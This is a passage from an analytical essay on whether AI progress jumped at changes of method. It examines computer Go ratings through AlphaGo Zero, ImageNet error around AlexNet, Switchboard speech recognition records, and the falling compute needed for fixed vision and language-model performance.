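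*Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!* (yoyoma, 2010) reported that Zen was the first program to hold 3 dan on KGS, in August 2010. Zen reached 5 dan in June 2011, and programs reached 6 dan in March 2012 (*Computers reach 6d on KGS*, 2012). That is five ranks in under three years. Some of this speed reflects time limits, because people play worse in fast games. Zen's account for slower games reached 5 dan about six months after its account for fast games, and Grace, who averaged Zen's ratings during its monthly tournaments, found progress closer to one dan a year. By either estimate, the 2006 change of method showed up as a faster climb over several years, with no sudden jump.

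After March 2012 the climb stopped. When DeepMind compared programs in late 2015, Zen and Crazy Stone, the strongest commercial ones, still had a highest KGS rank of 6 dan. Handicap games against players ranked 9 dan, the highest professional rank, show the same thing. Zen beat Takemiya Masaki with four stones in March 2012, which led Althofer to ask in *Provocative Question* how much further programs could go. Crazy Stone beat Ishida Yoshio with four stones in 2013, according to the record of the *Densei matches*. In 2015 a program called DolBaram beat Cho Chikun with four stones, and Crazy Stone lost to him with three. These are single games on varying hardware, but over three years no program won one of them with fewer than four stones.

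One player who replied to Althofer could not see how Monte Carlo tree search would ever reach the level of top professionals. He seems to have been right about the method, since no program reached that level with playouts alone. But Go programs in general were not nearing their limit.

### Programs and people on one Elo scale

Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo and older programs by running a tournament among them, and used AlphaGo's ten games against Fan Hui, the European champion, to place the ratings on a scale with human players. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports DeepMind's ratings of later versions. Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) gives an approximate rating for Lee Sedol, the 18-time international champion whom AlphaGo beat 4–1 in March 2016.

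| Player | Elo rating | Rank | Hardware during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Go (hand-written knowledge) | 431 | 5 kyu | 1 processor |
| Pachi (Monte Carlo tree search) | 1298 | 2 dan | 16 processors |
| Zen (Monte Carlo tree search) | 1888 | 6 dan | 8 processors |
| Crazy Stone (Monte Carlo tree search) | 1929 | 6 dan | 32 processors |
| Fan Hui | 2908 | professional 2 dan | |
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | 3140 | | 1,202 processors, 176 graphics chips |
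| Lee Sedol | about 3500 | professional 9 dan | |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | 3739 | | 48 TPUs (Google's neural-network chips) |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 4858 | | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 5185 | | 4 TPUs |

The human and computer ratings fit together reasonably well near the middle of the table. A gap of 239 points predicts a score of 80%, the score AlphaGo got against Lee Sedol, though five games are too few to test a rating closely. The top of the table is less certain. *Truth from Zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human, but most of that margin comes from games between DeepMind's own programs, and self-play exaggerated gaps in chess. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the version that beat Lee Sedol fits almost any gap above about 800 points. In the mailing-list thread *CGOS source on github* (2021), Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, blamed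 the Elo model for problems in a later rating list of Go programs.

Silver and colleagues equate 230 Elo points with one KGS rank, or one stone. By that conversion, the October 2015 version of AlphaGo was at a notional 11.3 dan, 5.3 ranks above Crazy Stone, the best program on sale. A trend rising one stone a year from 6 dan in March 2012 would have reached 9.6 dan by then. AlphaGo was therefore less than two years ahead of the long-run trend, despite its large lead over commercial programs.

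Other conversions give different answers. GNU Go and Crazy Stone are ten KGS ranks but only 1,498 points apart, or about 150 points a rank, which would put AlphaGo about four and a half years ahead of the trend. But computer-go.info treats a professional 2 dan like Fan Hui as equal to an amateur of about 6⅔ dan. AlphaGo won eight of its ten games against him, including the informal ones, which makes it about one rank stronger. That puts it at under 8 dan, behind the trend. The first public version of AlphaGo could therefore have been ahead of the trend or behind it, and no conversion brings it near the ten-year jump that AI Impacts counts as substantial.

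This uncertainty was gone by October 2017, when AlphaGo Zero was between about 5 and 16 years ahead of the line by the same three conversions. The highest figure assumes that ranks stay evenly spaced far above the best humans, which nobody has checked. From October 2015 to October 2017, DeepMind's programs gained about 1,000 Elo points a year, at least four times the earlier rate even if one stone is worth 230 points. The second change of method therefore changed the slope, and this change is much clearer than any jump in 2015.

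### Yamashita's forecast

In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and expected superhuman play in four years. Brundage counts this as one year off, which is fair if superhuman play began with AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in 2016. Grace's 2020 estimate puts it in 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, which would make Yamashita's forecast two years early.

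The long-run rate of one rank a year gives the same answer. Programs reached 5 dan on KGS in mid-2011, and computer-go.info treats a professional 9 dan as equal to an amateur 9 dan, so the remaining four ranks would have taken until mid-2015. A forecaster who used the rate from a different period would have predicted a different date, as the following calculations show.

| Forecast made | Level then | Period used for the rate | Ranks a year | Expected date of 9 dan |
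|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2011 | 5 dan | since mid-2009 | 2 | mid-2013 |
| Mid-2011 | 5 dan | three decades | 1 | mid-2015 |
| Early 2015 | 6 dan | three decades | 1 | early 2018 |
| Early 2015 | 6 dan | since mid-2009 | 0.9 | mid-2018 |
| Early 2015 | 6 dan | since March 2012 | 0 | never |

The forecasts made in 2015 are worse than Yamashita's, although the forecaster had four more years of data and was much closer to the event. Someone who looked only at the most recent years would have expected no progress. Even extrapolating from the latest rank at the long-run rate would have given a date about two years too late. Brundage agrees that the slowdown would probably have led Yamashita to push back his date, but doubts that a careful extrapolation would have given ten years or more.

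Expert predictions varied just as widely. Coulom had told *Wired* that a program would need perhaps another decade to beat professionals. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011 a contributor to *Computers reach 5d on KGS* guessed "maybe 10 years".

Yamashita's successful forecast is partial evidence that the trend survived. The long-run rate he used was measured over a period that included one change of method, and it gave a better forecast than the rate from any shorter period. However, the forecast looked wrong until the last few months. In September 2015 the best public programs were still at 6 dan, three ranks below the trend line, and one project then made up the whole difference.

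Luck also seems a likely explanation for the accuracy of Yamashita's forecast, because the record is so irregular. If the yearly change varies by about one stone around its average, the random-walk formula of Farmer and Lafond, applied to thirty years of history, gives a typical error of about 2.1 stones for a four-year forecast, or two years either way. One stone is a modest assumption for a series that once gained four stones in a year and then none for three. Such a forecast would come within a year of the correct date only a little over a third of the time. Brundage also knew of few attempts to extrapolate the trend, so Yamashita's may be remembered because it came close.

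### Hardware, data and staff

Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes a passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could advance suddenly. He argues that AlphaGo added little to the techniques AI researchers already had but "broke trends on Go performance". He concludes that an AI system can have most of the right components and still perform far worse than one that has them all. If he is right, forecasters can learn little about performance from a smooth history of techniques.

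Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote his analysis after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui but before it played Lee Sedol. He argues that AlphaGo should be compared with a trend that accounts for the hardware, data and staff used, and that it isn't obvious whether AlphaGo departed from such a trend. Individuals, pairs and small university groups built the earlier programs, while DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20 people. AlphaGo also ran on far more hardware than any earlier program Brundage knew of.

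His best evidence that most of AlphaGo's lead came from its hardware is DeepMind's own test of AlphaGo on different machines. With 48 processors and one graphics chip, its rating was 2181, only 252 points above Crazy Stone. But a second graphics chip raised the rating by 557 points, to 2738, while going from two chips to eight added only 152 more. With one chip, the search was probably waiting for the networks most of the time, so that version's rating is weak evidence of how strong the method is on modest hardware. A desktop computer with two graphics chips was not extravagant in 2015, and AlphaGo's 48 processors were not many more than Crazy Stone's 32.

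More hardware would not have closed the gap between the older programs and AlphaGo. Grace found that doubling a Go program's computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, and less with each further doubling. AlphaGo's 1,202 processors are just over five doublings from Crazy Stone's 32, which would add about 520 points at most. AlphaGo would still lead by nearly 700 points, or three ranks. This estimate leaves out AlphaGo's graphics chips. AlphaGo could use them because of its neural networks, and Crazy Stone could not, so it seems wrong to treat the chips' contribution as separate from the change of method.

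Brundage thought that training on human games might explain some of AlphaGo's strength and that a program trained only by self-play would be more impressive. AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone, and within 24 hours of training it overtook a version of the same network trained on human games.

The adjustment for staff is harder to check, because nobody has measured how many Elo points an extra programmer is worth. But other teams were improving quickly with neural networks before DeepMind announced its results. In December 2014, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey's network, which used no search, beat GNU Go in 86% of games. Facebook's darkfmcts3 gained two or three ranks in a few months to reach 5 dan, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached about 7 dan in January 2016. *Zen19K 8d* records that Zen reached 8 dan once it had a value network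 as well. The record would therefore probably have started rising again in 2016 without DeepMind, but more slowly.

Brundage also made a forecast for the Lee Sedol match by extending AlphaGo's gains from extra hardware to the match's longer thinking time. He estimated that these gains might be enough for a rating of about 3500. DeepMind also improved the program, which won with a rating of 3739, so the match is not a clean test of his estimate. Still, he correctly judged that AlphaGo could beat Lee Sedol, which the flat KGS record gave no reason to expect.

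### Training compute

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are a further test of Brundage's adjustment, because DeepMind used unusual amounts of computing to train them. AlphaGo Zero's first three-day run produced 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds of thinking per move, or roughly nine years of thinking time at 150 moves a game. The final version trained for 40 days on 29 million games. *On AI and Compute* describes an OpenAI analysis in which the computing used for the largest AI training runs doubled every 3.5 months from 2012, with DeepMind's Go programs at the top of the range. In later data on record-setting models, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are so far above the others that a straight line fits much better without them.

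This supports part of Brundage's argument. The two programs furthest above the trend in Go strength were also far above the trend in training compute, so their results do not show that ordinary spending would have produced the same leap. But this does not establish that the extra compute fully explains the leap, because the compute trend covers AI projects of every kind and does not show how many Elo points in Go a given increase in compute would add. No other team at the time trained a different kind of Go program on the same budget.

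DeepMind's comparisons suggest that design mattered a great deal. It trained four networks on the same set of games and gave each the same search. Replacing the older network design with a newer one, which has shortcuts that let information skip layers, added more than 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. AlphaGo Zero also needed only 4 TPUs to play, a twelfth of what the version that beat Lee Sedol had used, so its lead is larger after adjusting for hardware during play. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* reports that David Silver, who led the research, told reporters that algorithms had turned out to "matter much more" than data and computation. He was comparing AlphaGo Zero with earlier versions of AlphaGo. His point is fair for the design changes, but it understates how much self-play the result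 required.

Yudkowsky and Brundage are to some extent answering different questions. A forecaster in 2014 who wanted to know when a program would beat the best humans needed the unadjusted record, which rose far faster after 2015 than before. Adjusting for inputs would have helped only if the forecaster had also foreseen that a large company would take up a game that small teams had worked on for decades. Judging whether the new method was unusually productive for the resources it used requires the adjustment, and the adjusted evidence shows a real but smaller advance.

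Issawiki raises the question of whether strength also jumped inside DeepMind, and the answer could settle more of the dispute. If its researchers had tried many designs, each slightly better than the last, steady progress in the laboratory would have looked like a leap to the public. DeepMind's papers compare versions of the finished programs with parts removed, which range widely in strength, but the papers do not give a dated history of the designs its researchers tried and abandoned.

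## ImageNet error across network architectures

Researchers score image classifiers on labelled pictures, and from 2010 to 2017 the standard test was an annual contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut the best error from 25.8% to 16.4%, and its successors brought it down to 2.25% within five years. A forecast made just before this change of method would have been badly wrong, because the error dropped sharply in 2012 and then kept falling faster than before. But the earlier trend consists of only two scores, so nobody can say precisely how far the 2012 result fell below it.

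### The contest and its measure

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million pictures in more than 20,000 categories. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her students built it by paying people on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, and three people looked at each picture. The contest used 1,000 of the categories and gave every team the same set of about 1.2 million training pictures.

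Top-5 error is the share of pictures in a separate test set for which the official label is not among the five categories a system names. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5%. Each picture has only one official label, so the extra guesses allow for pictures that show several things. If a photograph of a desk is labeled "keyboard", a system that lists desk, monitor, mouse, lamp and keyboard is counted as correct.

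### From hand-designed features to AlexNet

Before 2012 the leading teams wrote by hand most of the rules their systems used to describe a picture. Oxford's 2012 entry was typical, according to the team descriptions that ImageNet published with the results. The system measured the colours and the directions of brightness changes in many small patches. It then summarised them in a list of 135,000 numbers, called a Fisher vector, which records how the patches differ from a typical mixture. Only the last stage learned from the labels, with one classifier for each category learning which weighted sum of those numbers best separated its own pictures from the rest.

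AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, worked directly on the colour values of the pixels. It was a convolutional network, whose layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position, the filter multiplies its weights by the values underneath and adds up the results. A filter with positive weights on the left and negative ones on the right produces a large number wherever the picture has a vertical edge. The next layer applies its own filters to the first layer's output, so it can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers can respond to parts of objects. Training adjusts the weights in every layer to reduce the error between the network's answers and the labels. The network therefore learns its features, whereas the other teams had designed theirs.

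This was a change of method, since AlexNet dropped the hand-designed features that earlier winners relied on. But Understanding AI points out that its design differed little from the networks Yann LeCun built in the 1990s, one of which had 60,000 weights. AlexNet had 60 million, and its creators trained it in about a week using two graphics chips and ImageNet's labelled pictures. The method had existed for well over a decade before there was enough computing power and data for it to take the record in 2012.

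AlexNet had an error of 16.4% when trained only on the contest's images, and 15.3% when also trained on extra images from the wider ImageNet collection. The runner-up, a team from Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%, and the next two teams had 27.0% and 27.1%. These three teams all used Fisher vectors. Tuning had brought their conventional systems to within one point of each other, and AlexNet was about ten points ahead.

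### The size of the 2012 jump

The table's winning errors without extra training data for 2010 to 2014 come from the organisers' own account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Those for 2015 and 2017 come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Cut from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hand-designed features | 28.2% | |
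| 2011 | Hand-designed features | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 37% (over two years) |

The best error fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, then by 9.4 points in 2012. At the earlier rate, 9.4 points would have taken 3.9 years instead of one, so the discontinuity is 2.9 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives the same figure, rounded to three. It also argues that error is unlikely to fall in a straight line, because going from 50% to 49% should be easier than going from 2% to 1%. If the logarithm of the error follows a straight line, the discontinuity is four years, and if the reciprocal does, it is six. With the 15.3% result, the three figures become 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years. All are below AI Impacts'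 ten-year threshold.

This is weak evidence that AlexNet was no great surprise. Two scores give only one yearly gain, with no way to tell whether it was typical, and AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". A small change in the data would also reverse the finding. If the 2010 winner's error rate had been 26.9% instead of 28.2%, the same calculation on the logarithm of error would give a ten-year jump.

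An error of that size in the baseline is quite possible, because the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories after the first contest and 90 after the second. Florent Perronnin, one of the 2011 winners, entered again in 2012 with a team from Xerox and the French institute INRIA. The team reported that its new system was about 2% better than one trained with the previous year's method, yet its error was 27.1%, higher than the 25.8% that won in 2011. The 2012 categories may have been harder, in which case the table understates AlexNet's improvement. Krizhevsky's team also tested a version of AlexNet on the 2010 pictures. Its error was 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best earlier published result, so new categories cannot explain much of the gap.

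Another reasonable baseline is the lowest error among systems with hand-designed features, which fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 26.2% in 2012, or one point a year. At that rate, AlexNet's lead over the runner-up was worth about 10 years of progress measured by error, 12 by its logarithm and 16 by its reciprocal. These figures are probably too high if the 2012 categories were harder. Still, the estimate ranges from three years to ten or more depending on which of the two short baselines is used, so the contest data are not enough to determine whether the jump was substantial by AI Impacts' standard.

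The PASCAL VOC contest began in 2005, earlier than ImageNet's, but its scores can't extend the baseline for the yearly change in top-5 error. It scored systems on how well they ranked pictures by the likelihood that each contained a given object. It was also a smaller test. *Academic competitions* (2023) says that image classification before ImageNet involved thousands of pictures and dozens of categories, and PASCAL VOC had 20 categories. A series of its scores could still show whether hand-designed systems had been improving steadily.

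### Faster progress after the jump

The evidence for a change of slope is much better. From 2012 to 2015 the best error fell by 4.3 points a year, compared with 2.4 before AlexNet. In proportional terms it fell by about 40% a year, compared with 9%. Progress therefore sped up on both scales, though by much more in proportional terms.

Extending the 2010–2011 trend to 2015 gives an error of 16% with a straight line, or 18% with a constant proportional decline. The actual error was 3.57%. Restarting both projections from AlexNet's score, to allow for a one-off jump, still gives 9% and 13%. After 2015 the error fell more slowly, by about 21% a year, but this was more than twice the rate before AlexNet.

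The networks behind this progress differed considerably in design. GoogLeNet ran filters of several sizes side by side. ResNet used the layer-skipping shortcuts that later strengthened AlphaGo Zero, which made it possible to train a network with 152 layers. These designs kept the part that had made AlexNet win, layers of filters learned from labelled pictures. They therefore count as improvements within one method under the definition used for chess and Go, though some histories treat them as breakthroughs.

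The error curve fits this classification, since the winning error fell by 29%, 43% and 47% in successive years and no single design stands out as AlexNet does. However, the definition of a paradigm affects how robust trends appear. AlexNet, the one change in this record that replaced the main technique, broke the trend. An analyst who counted GoogLeNet and ResNet as new paradigms would find two changes that the post-2012 trend survived easily, and could conclude that changes of method seldom matter.

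EfficientNet (2019) came partly from architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs and keeps the best performers. This changed how researchers found a design, but EfficientNet was still a convolutional network. The vision transformer (2020) is a better candidate for a change of method. It cuts an image into patches, and each layer lets every patch draw information from all the others, so it doesn't need convolutional filters.

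By then the contest had been over for three years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that accuracy was still rising in 2020, but more slowly than before, so the top-5 record is not a good test of the transformer's effect. The switch to transformers also seems to have depended on scale. In an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, a miniature vision transformer performed poorly when it had only as much computing as one of LeCun's 1989 networks.

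### The cost of reaching a fixed accuracy

Another measure of progress is how much computation each new design needs to reach a fixed accuracy. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained AlexNet and later networks and counted the arithmetic operations each needed to reach 79.1% top-5 accuracy, which their AlexNet had achieved. By 2019 the number of operations had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would have cut the cost 11-fold.

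GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less computing than AlexNet to match its accuracy, and EfficientNet needed 44 times less. In between, the record for least computing was held by MobileNet (11 times less) and then two versions of ShuffleNet (21 and 25 times), all small networks for devices such as phones. ResNet, which nearly halved the contest error in 2015, never held this record. Hernandez and Brown also tested a version of VGG, the 2014 runner-up, which ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed more computing to reach any given accuracy. The designs that win contests are often not the ones that save computing, and a trend can look smooth in one measure while new designs change the other greatly.

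The 44-fold figure depends on details of training. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images, and stopping it there would have reduced the saving to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also adjusted how quickly the later networks' weights changed during training, which often improved those networks' measured efficiency two- to fourfold. But they found almost the same halving time, 17 months, when they required the higher accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet.

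The efficiency trend also starts at AlexNet, immediately after the change of method. No earlier system had reached AlexNet's accuracy, so there was no earlier compute figure to compare. Hernandez and Brown suggest that the first system to achieve something new may be 100 or more times as efficient as scaling up its predecessors, but they did not measure this for AlexNet. Their trend therefore shows steady progress within the convolutional method, but it cannot show whether efficiency improved at the same rate across the switch from hand-designed features.

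Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the rate Hernandez and Brown calculated could vary by about a factor of ten depending on the accuracy chosen. They instead fitted one formula to the results of many published networks:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D),

where σ is again an S-shaped curve, C is the effective amount of computing and D the effective amount of data. In their fit, C rises by 0.159 for each year after 2012 and by 0.154 for each unit of the natural logarithm of computing. One year of better algorithms is therefore worth as much as multiplying the computing by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. That means a halving of the computing needed every eight months or so, close to the nine months Erdil and Besiroglu report. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, wide enough to include the 16 months of the earlier estimate.

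Erdil and Besiroglu also divided the gains between causes. From AlexNet to the 50-layer ResNet, 65% of the improvement came from algorithms and 35% from more computing. From AlexNet to a large vision transformer, algorithms and computing each contributed 44%, and data contributed the rest. The split was similar for a large residual network trained on extra pictures, at 41% for algorithms and 47% for computing. This similarity does not show that the transformer left the trend intact, because the formula assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate and would spread any sudden gain from a new architecture over the whole period. They also excluded networks designed by architecture search, because they expected the performance of those networks to grow differently with scale.

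### Saturation and label errors

By 2017, when the organisers retired the contest's classification task, its results had largely stopped distinguishing between methods. SENet, the last winner, had an error of 2.25%. Even a perfect system would have lowered the error by slightly less than the hand-designed systems did between 2010 and 2011, so no later change of method could have matched AlexNet's gain in percentage points.

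Comparisons with people also stopped being useful once networks had passed the best human result available. Researchers at AI Impacts and their friends tried the task, and the five participants had a median error of 19%, which AlexNet had already beaten. Russakovsky and colleagues set a more serious benchmark with an annotator who practised on several hundred pictures before labelling 1,500 from the test set. He got 5.1% wrong, compared with GoogLeNet's 6.8% on the same pictures. ResNet's winning entry passed that level in 2015, as did a single ResNet, with an error of 4.49% on a different set of pictures. The benchmark is only a rough guide to human ability because it is based mainly on one person.

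Some of the remaining errors were also due to wrong labels in the test set. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that about 0.3% of the 1,500 pictures had a wrong label. If that rate applied to the whole test set, wrong labels accounted for about 1% of the 2010 winner's error and 13% of SENet's. The estimate is based on only about five mislabelled pictures, so the true rate could easily be 0.1% or 0.8%. At 0.8%, wrong labels could account for a third of SENet's apparent mistakes.

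Pictures with many objects cause a similar problem even when their labels are accurate. A system can name five objects in the picture and still be marked wrong because the official label is a sixth. To improve on such pictures, it has to learn which object the labellers tended to choose. Below an error of about 2%, further gains would increasingly have come from matching those choices, so a given reduction in error would not have meant the same improvement in recognising objects as it did in 2012.

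## Speech recognition, word prediction and protein structure prediction

Researchers had scored speech recognisers on telephone calls for more than fifteen years before deep neural networks arrived, and a contest in protein structure prediction had run for 24 years when DeepMind first entered it. These baselines are far longer than ImageNet's, which consists of two scores, though the tests in both fields kept changing. Both fields had slow years, and progress sped up once neural networks took over. In word prediction, by contrast, the computing needed for a given performance seems to have fallen at about the same rate before and after the main change of method.

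### Telephone speech and the stall

Switchboard is a collection of recorded telephone calls in which strangers discuss a set topic. Researchers score a program's transcript of such calls by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken.

If a caller says "yeah I think it was" and the program writes "I think it is a", it has missed one word, got one wrong and added one. That makes three errors in five words, or 60%.

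Until about 2010, the best speech recognition programs typically used hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures, according to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*. The hidden Markov model treated speech as a chain of states, each standing for part of a sound. A Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of bell curves) estimated how likely each state was to have produced each 25-millisecond slice of audio. A separate language model estimated how likely each word was given the words before it, and the program searched for the sentence that best fit the models combined.

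*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) collected this table's figures up to 2015. The later figures are records published by IBM and Microsoft.

| Date | System | Word error rate | Test calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Hidden Markov model | 43% | early Switchboard |
| 2000 | Cambridge University, Gaussian mixtures | 19.3% | 2000 set |
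| 2004 | IBM, Gaussian mixtures | 15.2% | 2004 set |
| 2015 | IBM, deep networks | 8.0% | 2000 set |
| October 2016 | Microsoft, deep networks | 5.8% | 2000 set |
| March 2017 | IBM, deep networks | 5.5% | 2000 set |
| August 2017 | Microsoft, deep networks | 5.1% | 2000 set |
| By 2022 | IBM, deep networks | 4.3% | 2000 set |

Progress in the 1990s came in small steps. ISIP, a speech research institute, describes early Switchboard projects that each cut the error by about one point, for example from 46.4% to 45.3%. The 2000 test also had a harder half, CallHome, made up of calls between friends and relatives. NIST (2000), the US standards institute that ran the test, reports a 25.4% error for Cambridge across both halves, which implies about 31% on CallHome.

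Robert Fortner's *Rest in Peas* (2010) declared speech recognition dead. It said that accuracy had peaked at 80% in 2001, that more data and computing had made no difference since, and that the US defence research agency DARPA had moved its money elsewhere. A reply in *Speech Technology*, "Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet", called the essay poorly informed and compared it to declaring aeronautical engineering dead because airliners cannot reach the moon. The reply defended the usefulness of speech recognition but did not dispute that accuracy had stopped improving.

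Fortner wrongly gave 2002 as the last year in which NIST tested conversational speech. IBM's 15.2% error rate came from a DARPA evaluation in 2004, and it was better than it looks because the 2004 calls were harder than those in the 2000 set. In 2017 one of IBM's neural networks had an error rate of 7.2% on the 2000 set and 10.1% on the 2004 set. If the 2004 system found the newer calls harder by the same ratio, its error rate on the 2000 set would have been about 11%. The old method was therefore probably still improving until 2004, and the stall came later than Fortner thought. Progress did stall after that, since IBM's best published result on the 2000 set just before its 2015 system was 10.4%.

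### Deep networks and human parity

A year after Fortner's essay, Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep network and kept the hidden Markov model. On calls from a 2003 test, the error fell by a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. A year later, AlexNet lowered the best ImageNet error by a similar proportion, 36%. Seide (2013), in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, reported that the reduction on Switchboard had grown to over 40% and called it "arguably the largest gain obtained through a single technology" in the field.

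Yet 18.5% was not a record. Seide, Li and Yu compared two simple systems that went through the audio once and, unlike most leading systems, did not adapt to the speaker. Their result shows how much better the new component was, but the best published scores did not jump in 2011. Saon and colleagues report that several laboratories later reached 12–14% on the 2000 set with deep networks and much simpler systems than before, which is probably about what the old method had achieved in 2004.

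The record error rate then fell from 8.0% in May 2015 to 5.1% in August 2017, or about 18% a year. Between 2000 and 2004 it had fallen by 6% a year on the raw figures, or about 13% a year after adjusting for the harder test. By either measure, the error rate fell faster after the change of method.

The adjustment matters much more when testing a forecast. Extending the raw figures for 2000 and 2004 at a constant percentage rate gives an error of 7.9% for 2015, close to the actual 8.0%, while the adjusted figures give a little over 2%. The raw forecast seems to have been accurate because the harder test hid some of the early progress, which made up for the forecast missing the stall.

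In 2015, Saon and colleagues extrapolated from past trends and expected programs to match the human error rate, then put at about 4%, within a decade. Microsoft claimed to have done so 17 months later. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) gave the test calls to professional transcribers as part of their normal work and measured an error rate of 5.9%, against 5.8% for Microsoft's system. They traced the old 4% figure to a "personal communication" with no clear origin.

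IBM disputed the claim. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017), three transcribers worked on the calls and a senior one checked their work. The best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1%. On CallHome, the same transcriber had an error rate of 6.8%, against 10.3% for IBM's program. IBM also found that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training data, which favoured the programs. Five months later, Microsoft's program also reached 5.1%, according to *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017). So the forecast was several years too slow if human error is between 5% and 6%, and about right if it is 4%.

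By 2017, much of the remaining measured error came from the test itself. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that conversational speech has no objectively correct transcript, only transcripts made by other people. Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021), in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, described their IBM results as "practically reaching the limit of the benchmark". Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, paid a linguist to correct the reference transcripts and fixed a script that split every contraction into separate words. With these and other scoring changes, IBM's error rate fell from 4.3% to 2.3%, while two commercial human transcription services scored 4.3% and 4.8%. Nearly half of the last errors had therefore come from the test or the scoring rules, so a one-point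 improvement in 2017 meant much less than one in 2000.

### Perplexity from word counts to recurrent networks

The language models inside speech recognisers predicted the next word, and researchers score such predictions by perplexity. This is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next, so a lower perplexity is better. If a model gives the three words of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01, their product is 0.001, its cube root is 0.1, and the perplexity is 10. The average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among ten equally likely words.

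The n-gram model was the standard method for word prediction for decades. It counts how often each word followed the preceding few words in a large body of text. In Fortner's essay, for example, "serve as the inspiration" is ten times more likely than the similar-sounding "serve as the installation". An n-gram model uses only those few words, whereas a recurrent neural network processes the text one word at a time and keeps a summary of everything so far. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network that retains information for longer.

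Microsoft's 2016 paper directly compares language models on one set of telephone transcripts. A model of four-word sequences had a perplexity of 69.4. Adding recurrent networks lowered this to 57.2, and using LSTMs lowered it to 50.5. With the rest of the recogniser unchanged, the word error rate fell from 8.6% to 6.8%. This is useful evidence that perplexity measured something practical, but it tracked the error rate only loosely. One change to the network cut perplexity from 60.9 to 59.0 without changing the error rate.

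All of these scores come from one laboratory at one date, so they show how much the new method helped but not whether the record was already falling at that rate. A longer series exists for a related quantity, the amount of computation needed to reach a fixed perplexity.

### The computing needed for a fixed perplexity

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 whose perplexity researchers had measured on Wikipedia text or news text. They fitted the formula

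loss = A / N^α + B / D^β,

where loss is the logarithm of perplexity, N is the effective size of the model, D is the effective amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. "Effective" means that one parameter or one word of text counts for more each year, by a constant percentage, as algorithms improve. The fitted percentages say how quickly better algorithms can replace computing.

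The computing needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is close to the nine months that Erdil and Besiroglu found for image recognition with a similar formula. At that rate, the computing needed fell by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023, though Ho and colleagues warn that no pair of models in their data shows a reduction that large. They also estimate that computing budgets grew about a millionfold over the same period, and that this growth contributed more to performance than algorithms did.

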